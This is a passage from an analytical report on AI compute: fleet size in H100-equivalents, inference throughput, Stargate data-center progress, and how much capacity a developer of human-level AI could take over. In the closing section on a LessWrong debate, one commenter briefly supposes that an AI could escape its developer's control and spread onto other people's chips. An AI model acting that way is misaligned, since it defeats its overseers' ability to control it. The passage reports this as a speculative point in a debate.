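Growth may have slowed further, but the change isn't statistically significant. It may also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Epoch AI notes that Nvidia hadn't recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July. Google's supply has been growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, or 2 million H100-equivalents, in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, twice the computing power of the previous quarter.

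These figures give a rough estimate of the capacity running at the end of 2026. The total sold tripled to 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025, so companies bought about 13 million that year. If sales grew 2.5-fold, they bought about 33 million in 2026, which brings the total to 53 million. Allowing for the lag, between 33 and 42 million of these would be running. A separate growth figure gives a similar result. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the 16 million sold by September 2025 would become about 42 million by September 2026. With a one-quarter lag, all of these would be running by December.

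Press reports can make the fleet look smaller by counting chips rather than H100 equivalents. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes a New York Times article from July 2026 that put the number of AI chips in the world's data centers at about 20 million, but a recent chip has more computing power than one H100.

### Checking the count against electricity

Running tens of millions of H100-equivalents would take a lot of electricity. In January 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the chips it tracked would draw more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses on average, and that whole data centers would draw more than 20 gigawatts. This estimate can't confirm the number of chips running, because Epoch AI got it by multiplying the number of chips by their rated power.

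OpenAI's capacity gives a better test because the company reported its own gigawatts. It added 1.3 gigawatts during 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* converts to about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. At that ratio, the 21 to 26 million H100-equivalents that should have come online worldwide in 2026 would need 21 to 26 gigawatts, whereas Amodei estimated only 10 to 15 gigawatts for the whole industry.

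The gap is large, but Amodei was giving round numbers in an interview, and chips bought in 2026 may use less power per unit of computing than the ones OpenAI added. The gap could also mean that companies are buying chips faster than they can find power for them. In that case, even a two-quarter lag is too short, and fewer than 33 million H100-equivalents are running.

Satellite images and building permits provide evidence that doesn't come from sales. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a project that uses both to track individual sites. In July 2026 the project covered just over 60 sites, with about 27% of the world's AI computing power, according to Liang (2026), *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*. By September it covered 86 sites, with an estimated 44%, so more than half was still at sites it hadn't checked. Coverage probably rose so quickly because Epoch AI was adding sites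 it hadn't examined before.

### How much text the chips can produce

The capacity to run AI workers depends on how much output these chips can produce. Epoch AI's May 2026 calculation assumed that every Blackwell chip in the world at the end of 2025 was running Kimi K2.6. Those chips amounted to about 48,000 racks of 72, with roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. In the base case, each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets a 1,000-token reply.

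For each stage, Epoch AI estimated the time needed for arithmetic and for moving data, and used the longer of the two, since a chip can do both at once. Suppose a rack serves B users together. Reading one user's 8,000 tokens takes about 1 millisecond of arithmetic. The rack also has to load the model's weights from memory. Kimi's trillion weights take up half a byte each, or 500 gigabytes, and the rack can move 576 terabytes a second, so loading them takes 0.9 milliseconds. The rack does this only once for the whole group, so with more than a few users the arithmetic takes longer than the loading.

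While writing a 1,000-token reply, the rack rereads the weights from memory for every token, which takes about 868 milliseconds in total, regardless of the number of users. It also rereads what it has stored about each conversation, which adds about 0.5 milliseconds per user. The arithmetic takes only about 0.5 milliseconds per user, so reading memory takes longer than the arithmetic.

Operators therefore use the idle arithmetic capacity to start reading the next group's requests. With this overlap, one full cycle takes the longer of two times, in milliseconds:

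arithmetic: 1.5 × B

memory: 869 + 0.5 × B

Dividing the tokens written by the cycle time gives the rack's output.

| Users served together | Arithmetic | Memory | Tokens written per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 ms | 919 ms | 109,000 |
| 500 | 750 ms | 1,119 ms | 447,000 |
| 869 | 1,304 ms | 1,304 ms | 667,000 |
| 1,500 | 2,250 ms | 1,619 ms | 667,000 |

Beyond 869 users, adding more doesn't increase the rack's total token output, and each user waits longer. The limit is lower when requests are long, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, and this part of the computation grows with the square of the length. With 25,000 tokens of input, a rack reaches its maximum output at about 130 users.

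Epoch AI also allowed for speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass. This increases output by 1.6 to 2 times when memory is the bottleneck.

Real machines are slower than this. Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design as K2.6, on Nvidia chips. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their advertised arithmetic speed and 30% of their memory speed, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These corrections reduced the estimate for a GB200 rack from about 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. The uncorrected formulas had overestimated the test results fivefold on average, though by less in the fastest runs. None of the fastest tests used a full rack, so the estimate for a whole rack is an extrapolation.

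| Input per request | Typical use | Output of all Blackwell chips, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | general questions | 20 billion tokens per second |
| 25,000 tokens | an average coding-agent request | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | a long agent session | 500 million |

An AI worker that handles whole projects would probably make long requests, which puts it toward the bottom of this table. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX InferenceXv3* (August 2026) describes real use as long conversations with many steps, in which successive requests repeat much of the same text. It adds tests based on coding agents to SemiAnalysis' earlier tests, which used fixed request lengths. Chips can store the results of processing repeated text and reuse them, so Epoch AI's figure for the longest requests, which treats each request as new, is probably too low for agents.

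### How fast output is growing

Epoch AI's May estimate of 3.4-fold yearly growth in inference capacity is the growth rate of the chips' arithmetic speed. Their memory speed was growing 4.1-fold a year, but in the long run capacity grows only as fast as the slower-growing of the two.

Li later measured faster growth, with the capacity to run AI agents rising 4.6-fold in a year while arithmetic capacity rose 2.6-fold. Li's index also accounts for memory and for how quickly chips exchange data, both of which matter when requests are long. If newer chips keep improving in this way, c, the number of H100-equivalents each AI worker needs, will fall even if the model stays the same. A forecast that counts only H100-equivalents will then underestimate how many AI workers the fleet can support.

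### Demand for tokens

To judge whether these chips are enough, Epoch AI looked at how many tokens people already use. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, probably counting both what users send and what the models write. If users send eight tokens for every one they get back, Google's models write about 130 million a second. Exponential View, a research newsletter, estimated that all providers process about 5 billion a second. The tenfold growth in demand comes from these two totals.

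These totals mix cheap and expensive models, so Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens software engineers might use. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which works out to about 1 million written tokens per employee per day. Some engineers at Apple may spend up to $300 a day on AI, which would buy 25 million written tokens from Kimi K2.6. About 47% of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers use AI daily. If they all used it at these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion written tokens a second.

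This is mostly coding work, so it should be compared with the 6 billion tokens a second that Blackwell chips could generate for average coding-agent requests. At the top of the range, demand is already two-thirds of that. If demand grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, demand would pass supply in about four and a half months. At the bottom of the range, it would take a little over three years, or more than four if supply grows 4.6-fold a year, as Li found for agents. The calculation leaves out the 60% of the world's computing power that isn't in Blackwell chips.

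The demand figures are less reliable than the supply figures. Apple's $300 is a spending limit, and few engineers may reach it. Most engineers don't work for companies that pay for as much AI as Meta does. Requests have become longer, which inflates token counts without a matching increase in useful work. Better models can raise or lower demand for the big ones. A smaller model that matches last year's large one frees up hardware but also makes new uses affordable. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that the number of people using AI almost daily had more than doubled, and that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology.

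### The shortage of 2026

The 30% rise in rental prices early in 2026, Anthropic's usage limits, and the price Anthropic paid for extra capacity are more direct evidence of a shortage. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Even if half of that was for Colossus 2, Anthropic was paying about $25,000 a year per H100-equivalent for Colossus 1. OpenAI spent about $16,000 per H100-equivalent in 2025, or $16.3 billion on a fleet that averaged roughly 1 million. Anthropic probably had no cheaper options if it agreed to pay that much more.

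Still, 30% is a modest increase if demand was growing three times as fast as supply. Long contracts fix many customers' prices, and some users probably switched to smaller models. Demand for hardware may also have grown much less than the tenfold growth in tokens suggests.

Capacity kept growing over the summer. Anthropic's spending on compute rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter to nearly $10 billion in the third. On November 18 Epoch AI's *AI chips* still described demand for AI chips as greater than supply, as Microsoft had in October. But about two weeks later The Information reported unsold servers and falling rental rates. Rental prices are better evidence than statements from companies that sell capacity, so the shortage had probably eased by early December, at least for some kinds of chips.

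If human-level AI arrived during a shortage like the one in the spring, a developer that couldn't outbid existing customers would have to wait for new chips, though perhaps not for long. A fleet that grows 2.5-fold a year grows by about a quarter every three months. With 33 to 42 million H100-equivalents running, that is 8 to 11 million new ones in the first three months, although companies will have reserved many of them. If human-level AI arrived when chips were sitting idle, the developer could rent those immediately, before new capacity was built.

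## Turning announced projects into a capacity estimate: the case of Stargate

Most of the chips that will be running in 2028 are still only planned, and a company can announce a plan long before it has the electricity or the money for it. In the best-known example, Stargate, OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank announced in January 2025 that they would spend $500 billion over four years on AI data centers in the United States, with a goal of 10 gigawatts. By late November 2026, one site was running, with about 0.8 gigawatts of IT power.

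A reasonable forecast for 2028 lies between the 0.8 gigawatts and the full 10, depending on how far along each site is and what could still delay it.

### The steps from announcement to switch-on

Land is the first thing a developer needs, but it costs little compared with chips, so a purchase is weak evidence that a data center will follow. Epoch AI's April 2026 survey, *OpenAI Stargate*, covers seven locations, including Lordstown, Ohio. Workers had cleared some land there, but satellite images showed no large data center under construction, and the town has banned future ones.

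Permits and electricity come next. Connecting to the grid can take a long time, so at least three of the seven sites will get some or all of their electricity from on-site natural gas plants. These plants require an air permit and a gas supply, while grid power requires a contract with a utility. DTE Energy will supply the Michigan site and is due to provide the full load by December 2027, though that date can move by a year, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Michigan*.

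Construction is the easiest step for outsiders to follow. Satellite images show foundations, steel frames and roofs, and the chillers are too big to hide, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points out. Work can start slowly, as it did at Project Jupiter, the New Mexico site, where builders broke ground in September 2025. Seven months later Cleanview, a company that tracks data centers and power plants, found that nothing had been built above the foundations.

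After a building is finished, the owner of the chips still has to install and test the racks. That owner is Oracle at most Stargate sites and SoftBank at the others. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* adds six months to each building's official completion date before counting it as running. Oracle was faster at the first building in Abilene, Texas, where it delivered the first racks in June 2025 and the building was fully running by about the end of September.

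Even when a building starts running is hard to tell from outside. Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene looked finished in satellite images from March 24, 2026, and the April survey counted them as running, which gave the site 0.6 gigawatts. But Oracle wrote on April 22 that 200 megawatts were operating, enough for only two buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* now estimates that buildings 3 and 4 started running in late May. For a few weeks, the best public estimate of Stargate's running capacity was therefore about twice the real figure.

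A project has to get through every step, so the chances multiply:

share running by date T = P(permits) × P(power, given permits) × P(buildings finished by T, given power) × P(chips running by T, given buildings)

A project that must complete four steps, each with a 90% chance of success, has a 66% chance of completing them all. With six steps, the chance falls to 53%. Each step needs its own discount because the steps fail in different ways. A refused permit can end a project, whereas late racks usually delay it by a few months. The discount also shrinks as a site progresses, because a site with finished buildings is waiting only for chips.

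The power supply can also limit how much of a site can run without stopping the project. The campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will draw about 2 gigawatts, but VoltaGrid, the company that will power it, at first had a permit for only 709 megawatts of gas engines, enough for about a third of the site. On November 19, 2026, Texas gave VoltaGrid a new permit for 2,582 megawatts, as Thomas (2026) reported in Cleanview's newsletter, which is enough for the whole site.

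### Where each site stands

Announcements mix IT power with facility power. Vantage, the developer at Shackelford, describes the campus as 1.4 gigawatts, which is its IT power alone. The table uses IT power for every site except Lordstown. Most of the figures come from Epoch AI's records of individual sites, including *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, *OpenAI Stargate Milam* and *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin*.

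| Site | Announced | Planned | Running | Latest sign of progress | Expected finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | January 2025 | 824 MW | 824 MW (618 MW confirmed) | Six of eight buildings delivered by September 10, 2026 | About November 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | September 2025 | 1,400 MW | 0 | Full gas permit, November 2026 | August 2027 to November 2028 |
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | September 2025 | 1,750 MW | 0 | Structural work, June 2026 | End of 2028 |
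| Milam County, Texas | September 2025 | 857 MW | 0 | First building framed, March 2026 | End of 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 2025 | 902 MW | 0 | Two buildings half roofed, July 2026 | End of 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 2025 | 988 MW | 0 | Groundwork, March 2026 | End of 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | September 2025 | Under 300 MW (facility) | 0 | Some land cleared, February 2026 | Unknown |
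| Pike County, Ohio | August 2026 | 8,000 MW | 0 | Lease signed, August 2026 | First 800 MW in 2028, the rest by 2032 |
| Georgia coast | 2026 | Not stated | 0 | Power contract under review, August 2026 | Unknown |

Stargate's six sites other than Lordstown, Pike County and Georgia add up to about 6.7 gigawatts of IT power, or more than 9 gigawatts for the whole facilities, which is close to the original goal. But 5.9 of the 6.7 gigawatts aren't running yet, and most of that is due in the last weeks of 2028.

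The partners' measure of progress made the project look further along. *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. 'Stargate' datacenters* (Goldman, 2025) described the September 2025 expansion as a $400 billion challenge to Microsoft and Meta. The partners said then that they were ahead of schedule, but the schedule was for securing funding and commitments by the end of 2025. Data Center Frontier's *Scaling Stargate* noted that they had published no dates for switching on individual sites.

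### What changed in 2026

Stargate began as a joint venture, but OpenAI and Oracle were soon planning 4.5 gigawatts of data centers apparently outside the venture and without SoftBank, according to heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*. OpenAI called these "Stargate Sites" too, and the name now covers almost any large data center that OpenAI has promised to use. OpenAI doesn't own the chips at the seven sites in the April survey, and in Pike County it will lease the whole campus. It comes closest to having its own site in Georgia, where it arranged the electricity itself.

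This arrangement lets OpenAI change its plans. It had intended to expand Abilene, its main site, from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts of facility power, but by April 2026 it had decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then took over the adjacent 900 megawatts, so the world's fleet lost little or nothing. An estimate of the fleet should still count those 900 megawatts, but an estimate of what OpenAI could run on the threshold date should not.

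Fuel is the main problem in New Mexico. Project Jupiter will run on up to 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells, which make electricity from natural gas without burning it. In July the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that gas supply problems could delay the project by one or two years, according to ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* ("Four plan Bs, all of them failures", 2026). The project has also met protests and lawsuits. In September Oracle promised New Mexico 2 gigawatts of renewable energy, but the data center itself will still use gas (Darth Sahara, *Oracle пообещала 2 ГВт возобновляемой энергии для Нью-Мексико*, 2026). The promise may calm some opponents, but it doesn't solve the gas supply problems.

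In Georgia the obstacle was the utility regulator. OpenAI wants to build a $20 billion data center near the coast that would use three times as much electricity as the city of Atlanta. Skibell (2026), in *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia*, reported that Georgia Power postponed the start of its 25-year contract with OpenAI on August 13, after state regulators signaled that they would object to it. The voluntary delay gave the utility 12 days to fix the contract, while a formal objection would have delayed it by 30 days. Either delay is short for a project of this size, but this one came before construction, when a regulator can still refuse.

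The largest addition came four days later. OpenAI signed a 20-year lease for a campus on the site of a former uranium plant in Pike County, Ohio, which SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy will build, own and operate. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reported that SB Energy plans a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines to supply it. The headline figure of 10 gigawatts is for this power supply. The planned IT power is 8 gigawatts, with 800 megawatts due in 2028.

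Nvidia, which will supply the chips, is guaranteeing the land, power and buildings for the first 4.25 gigawatts and can choose to extend the guarantee to all 8, according to Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*. If OpenAI abandons the lease and SB Energy can't find another tenant, Nvidia will reportedly cover the loss, up to $105 billion if SB Energy has to sell the site. A lender can therefore finance the guaranteed part even if it doubts that OpenAI will be able to pay rent for 20 years. The other 3.75 gigawatts don't have that backing for now, so a forecast should discount them more heavily.

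Delays at the big sites have led developers to look for smaller ones. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reported in September that both companies wanted sites of 20 to 30 megawatts to cover demand while the gigawatt projects were under construction. It would take about 50 to 70 of these to match the Shackelford site. Nvidia also plans to refit small existing buildings, according to *US election backlash reshapes AI data center expansion strategies* (Hess, 2026). Small sites could help in 2027, but they can't replace the large ones.

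OpenAI needs the extra capacity because Stargate provides only part of its growth. Abilene went from two running buildings to eight during 2026, which added about 0.9 gigawatts of facility power. OpenAI had tripled its capacity in each of the previous two years. To triple it again from 1.9 gigawatts, it would have needed another 3.8, and Abilene could have supplied only about a quarter of that. The rest would have to come from rented cloud capacity.

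### Local opposition and the November elections

AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* cites a March 2026 Gallup survey in which 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centers in their area. By the summer, 54% told the Pew Research Center that data centers were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January. Opponents did well in the November midterm elections.

OpenAI responded within two days with new data-center policies, which ABC News' *OpenAI issues new data center policies after midterm elections* (2026) reported on November 5. It promised to cover its own power costs and post financial guarantees, according to Gioino's *The midterms didn't stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it* (2026). OpenAI had already made some promises of this kind. It said in *Expanding Stargate to Michigan* that the project, not local customers, would pay for any upgrades to the power system.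 In August it agreed to follow Texas's data-center standards, as San Angelo LIVE!'s *Abbott Says OpenAI Commits to Comply with Texas Data Center Standards* (2026) reported.

These promises address the complaint that residents pay for a data center's electricity, but they do less for people who object to noise, gas engines or the loss of farmland.

It is less clear whether OpenAI has changed its plans. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reported that the company was discussing lower expectations for its 2027 capacity, because winning candidates favored restrictions that threatened its permits. Two days later, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026), a Reuters story, gave the opposite impression, citing Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer. Both reports could be accurate, since OpenAI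 could continue its expansion and still expect less capacity in 2027. A reduction that year would affect little of Stargate anyway, because by Epoch AI's dates the only new capacity due in 2027 is 420 megawatts at Shackelford.

State governments have more direct power over the sites than Congress. Texas paused approvals of gas plants for data centers for about two months in the fall and resumed them in mid-November. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect, campaigned on pausing all data-center permits until new safeguards exist, but says a governor can't stop projects that already have permits. She takes office on January 19, two months after Shackelford got its permit. Projects without permits have a reason to hurry, and Thomas expects Texas to approve another 4 to 8 gigawatts of gas plants before she takes office.

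A pause on approvals therefore affects capacity in 2029 more than in 2027. Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* similarly presumed that an earlier Texas moratorium would have little effect on the nearly $90 billion of data centers already under construction in the state.

### How much of the plan to count

The simplest discount is the ratio of running to announced capacity. It depends heavily on what counts as announced.

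| Running capacity | Announced capacity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 618 MW, confirmed by Oracle | 6,721 MW at six sites | 9% |
| 824 MW, estimated | 6,721 MW at six sites | 12% |
| 824 MW, estimated | 14,721 MW, including Pike County | 6% |
| 1.0 million H100-equivalents | 17.8 million at six sites | 6% |

The ratio fell by half in August 2026 because OpenAI signed a lease, although nothing had gone wrong at any site. The ratio is lower in H100-equivalents than in megawatts because the later sites will have newer chips. Abilene has 12% of the six sites' power but only 6% of their computing capacity.

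The 12% ratio makes no sense for forecasting 2028 capacity, because it treats every unfinished building as a failure. Applied to the 10-gigawatt goal, it would give 1.2 gigawatts. A fairer ratio compares what is running with what the builders had promised by now. Abilene, with 824 megawatts, was due in the third quarter of 2026. Three-quarters of it was ready by September 10, and the rest by about November. Vantage promised the first Shackelford building, with 140 megawatts, for late 2026, but it will probably not run until August 2027. The builders have therefore delivered 824 of the 964 megawatts promised, or 85%.

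But Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture* gave 2026 as the expected completion date for the whole Shackelford project. If all of it was due then, the builders delivered 824 of 2,224 megawatts, or 37%. Two sites are a tiny sample, so the record supports only a rough range of 40% to 85%.

The next table applies this range to the capacity planned for the end of 2028. The percentages are judgments. The four sites with construction under way and no reported fuel problem get 40% in the cautious case and 70% in the middle one. Project Jupiter gets a lower share because of its gas supply. Judging by its stormwater permit, it will be finished at the end of 2027, so it could still run by the end of 2028 after a one-year delay, but not after a two-year delay. The first part of Pike County gets the lowest share because construction has barely begun. Its chips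 are assumed to match those planned for Michigan.

| Site | Planned for end of 2028 | Cautious | Middle | Everything on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | 824 MW | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shackelford, Milam, Michigan, Wisconsin | 4,147 MW | 40% | 70% | 100% |
| Project Jupiter | 1,750 MW | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Pike County, first part | 800 MW | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| **Total IT power** | 7.5 GW | 2.5 GW | 4.5 GW | 7.5 GW |
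| **Total H100-equivalents** | 20 million | 5.7 million | 11 million | 20 million |

Even the cautious total is more than three times the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had from all its suppliers at the end of 2025. The choice of discount changes the estimate for OpenAI by 14 million H100-equivalents, but it matters much less for the world total. If the world's fleet keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will reach 200 to 260 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, when 14 million would be less than a month's growth.

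The threefold gap between the cautious case and the full plan would matter for the world only if most other projects were similarly delayed. They could be, because the projects share some risks. For example, Cleanview calculated after the elections that newly elected governors could pause 41% of America's planned data centers.

The finish date matters as much as the percentage. Epoch AI has added about a year to the finish dates for Project Jupiter, Milam and Michigan. If all three met the earlier dates, Stargate would have about 4.8 gigawatts at the end of 2027. On Epoch AI's dates, it would have 1.2 gigawatts. A one-year delay at these three sites could therefore leave a developer that finished a human-level model at the end of 2027 with a quarter of the Stargate capacity it would otherwise have.

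### A project that went faster

Other builders have done better. Epoch AI's list of the largest sites, which included 99 by late November 2026, ranks Colossus 2 in Memphis first, with 1,246 megawatts of IT power and about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, ahead of New Carlisle, the Amazon site that Anthropic uses. xAI bought the Colossus 2 warehouse in March 2025 and reached more than a gigawatt there in about 20 months. The sites Epoch AI has studied took a median of two to two and a half years to get from land clearing to a gigawatt. Abilene, where clearing began at the end of May 2024, took about 29 months, which is close to typical.

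xAI saved time by starting with an existing building. It also used the site itself, so it didn't have to bring a developer, a chip owner, a tenant and a guarantor to agreement as OpenAI does. Few companies can copy that at ten sites at once.

Colossus 2 isn't typical either, because a list of the largest running sites leaves out the projects that failed. AIAIAI.FYI's map from November 18 shows 76 operating sites, 20 under construction and 8 contested, blocked or cancelled. These counts don't show how often projects run into trouble, because the first two groups come from Epoch AI, which mostly tracks projects far enough along to be visible from above, while the editors picked the 8 contested projects by hand.

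### Telling which projects will run

Electricity is probably the best early sign of whether a project will run. The chances are much better if it has a permit or a signed utility contract for its full load, with a date attached. Data Center Frontier's *Land & Expand* (2026), a review of new deals from early December, lists access to power, customer commitments and financing as the factors that now set projects apart.

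Customers and financing are weaker evidence on their own. Pike County has a 20-year tenant and Nvidia's backing for its first half, but it won't have any chips running before 2028. Financing does make it more likely that someone else will use the buildings if OpenAI drops out, just as Microsoft took over the land next to Abilene.

Completion dates for individual buildings are more useful than one date for the whole project. Vantage has filed them with Texas for all ten buildings at Shackelford, from February 2027 to May 2028, so anyone can check each one against satellite images and notice a delay months before the company admits it. The most reliable sign comes late, when the chillers are in place and the chip owner reports how many megawatts it has delivered, as Oracle did for Abilene in September. If a project has published only its total gigawatts and dollars, there is nothing to check,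 and forecasters can safely leave it out of a forecast for the next two years.

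## How much of the fleet a new model could take over

Companies will probably have 33 to 42 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2026, bought for chatbots, coding agents and recommendation systems. Those chips shorten the deployment lag only if the developer of the first human-level AI can get them and its model runs well on them. The usable share, u, depends on who controls the chips, what they would cost to get, what they are already used for, and how well older hardware suits a very large model.

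### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone owned about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All five companies except Meta rent some of their chips to other companies.

OpenAI owns very few chips, but it used 10% to 15% of the computing power running at the end of 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates for the five developers with the most compute. The last column divides each estimate by the number of H100-equivalents that were running, which is 16 million or 12 million depending on how long installation takes.

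| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of the running fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6–8% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4–5% |
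| Total | 6.1 million | – | 38–51% |

The figures for DeepMind and Meta are partly guesswork, because their parent companies use AI chips for many other things. Google's chief financial officer said that about half of its AI compute went to the cloud business in 2025. DeepMind's models use some of that half, since businesses buy access to them through the cloud. Epoch AI guessed 35% for the cloud half and 57% for the rest:

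DeepMind's share of Google's compute = 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

Epoch AI's middle estimate is that 52% of Meta's fleet goes to its AI lab and the rest to the systems that pick posts and advertisements. The lab's share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

At least half of the running fleet was therefore probably doing something other than research or inference for the five leading labs. Epoch AI doesn't have a full breakdown of this other work, but lists smaller developers, openly available models, image and video generation, biology, robotics and recommendation systems as likely sources of demand.

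The leaders' share has grown since. Dylan Patel (2026), founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in an August interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, that about a third of the capacity coming online this year was for OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies had 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If they get a third of the 21 to 26 million that should come online in 2026, they will have 10 to 12 million, or nearly 30% of the fleet, roughly 15% each.

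You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Parekh cites plans for Anthropic's capacity to grow from 1.4 gigawatts to 5 during 2026, nearly double in 2027 and pass 15 gigawatts in 2028.

Forecasts of how the two companies' share will grow differ mainly in speed. In Epoch AI's simple illustration, they start with 20% and grow a third faster than the world, so their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. Dylan Patel expects this to happen sooner. 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司* ("By 2028, most of the world's AI compute will belong to just two companies") summarizes his reasoning. The industry adds 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, and by the end of 2027 the two companies take half of the new capacity. Each new generation of chips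 does three to five times as much computing per watt, so 25 new gigawatts do the work of 75 to 125 old ones.

### Outbidding everyone else

If the developer could use only the chips it already had, u would be at most 15%. On the forum LessWrong, commenters on *Counting AGIs* argued about whether the developer could get more chips.

Stewart Hunter and Taylor count only the computing power that trained the first AGI. They considered adding commercial data centers in the United States and friendly countries, since older chips can run finished models, but decided against it. They argued that rival companies would compete for the same chips and that a government that built AGI would probably keep it on its own secure machines. They would double the estimate if the developer stopped training new models, and multiply it by two or three if several developers succeeded.

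Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought the argument about rivals was backwards. Suppose Company A has an AI that can do any remote job, including founding a company, and Company C rents out chips. Company A can earn more from each chip than any other customer, so it outbids them and spends the proceeds on more chips until it has them all. If Company B has an equally good AI, A and B bid against each other, and C's chips end up running human-level AI whoever wins. Byrnes agreed that a government might keep its AI locked away, but expected others to catch up within a few months. Thieves could also copy the weights, or the AI could escape its developer's control, and it might spread to other people's chips without anyone bidding for them.

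Another commenter, ryan_b, replied that Company A earns nothing until customers decide to buy, and that Company C has already promised much of its capacity to others. On this view, the new AI would at first get only a small part of the compute it didn't already have, though even that could be enough to run many more copies. Stewart Hunter and Taylor agreed that long contracts would keep some of the chips from the developer, and said it wasn't obvious how fast it could expand.

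They also thought AI might stay at about human level for years, for example because governments paused development or a war over Taiwan cut off the supply of chips. Byrnes answered that a war would stop new chips from arriving but wouldn't stop anyone from running a finished model on the chips already installed. That is a good reply about the war, but a pause is harder to judge, since a government that banned new models might also limit how widely companies could run the latest one.

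Byrnes accepted that the AI would run only on its developer's chips for a while, so the two sides disagree mainly about how long that would last. Events in 2026 provide some evidence on this question.

Anthropic took over Colossus 1, which SpaceX's own AI lab had been using, in the same month that it signed the deal. Byrnes described something similar, but with a far more capable AI. SpaceX also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October for $920 million a month. Epoch AI presumes that these are Blackwells, which would make them equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. Google would then be paying about $4.50 an hour for each H100-equivalent, roughly three times the $1.30 to $1.60 implied by prices in an August 2025 survey. Dylan Patel's figures suggest why a buyer would pay that much. A megawatt of compute costs about $10 million to $15 million, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50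 million from one.

Contracts would delay this kind of takeover by different amounts for different developers. Five-year rental contracts are typical. If every chip were on one, and the fleet kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the contracts ending in the next year would cover only chips installed four to five years ago:

1/2.5⁴ − 1/2.5⁵ = 2.6% − 1.0% ≈ 1.5% of the fleet

Waiting for contracts to expire would therefore free almost no chips. The developer would have to look for chips that their owners use themselves, tenants willing to give up their contracts for a price, and new chips that nobody has reserved. Colossus 1, which its owner had been using itself, changed hands within weeks. A tenant would have to negotiate with both its landlord and the new user, which might take several months. Some contracts are easier to end. 龙 writes in *IPO前的军备竞赛* ("The arms race before the IPO") that either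 side can cancel the SpaceX deal with 90 days' notice. That could also hurt Anthropic, because SpaceX could take the chips back if its own lab built human-level AI first.

New chips would help more. At 2.5-fold annual growth, 60% of the chips running a year after the threshold date would have been installed since that date. Many of them will already be under contract, but mostly to the companies most likely to reach the threshold. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730 billion of signed compute contracts for OpenAI, $672 billion for Anthropic and $71 billion for Microsoft, which ranks third. These totals use face values and include optional amounts, so the firm orders are smaller. If OpenAI or Anthropic reached the threshold first, its contracts would bring in new chips every month. A small start-up would have no such contracts and would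 probably need to license its model to one of the big companies. Contracts would probably delay a leading lab in gaining its first extra tenth of the fleet by three to nine months, and in gaining a majority by two years or more.

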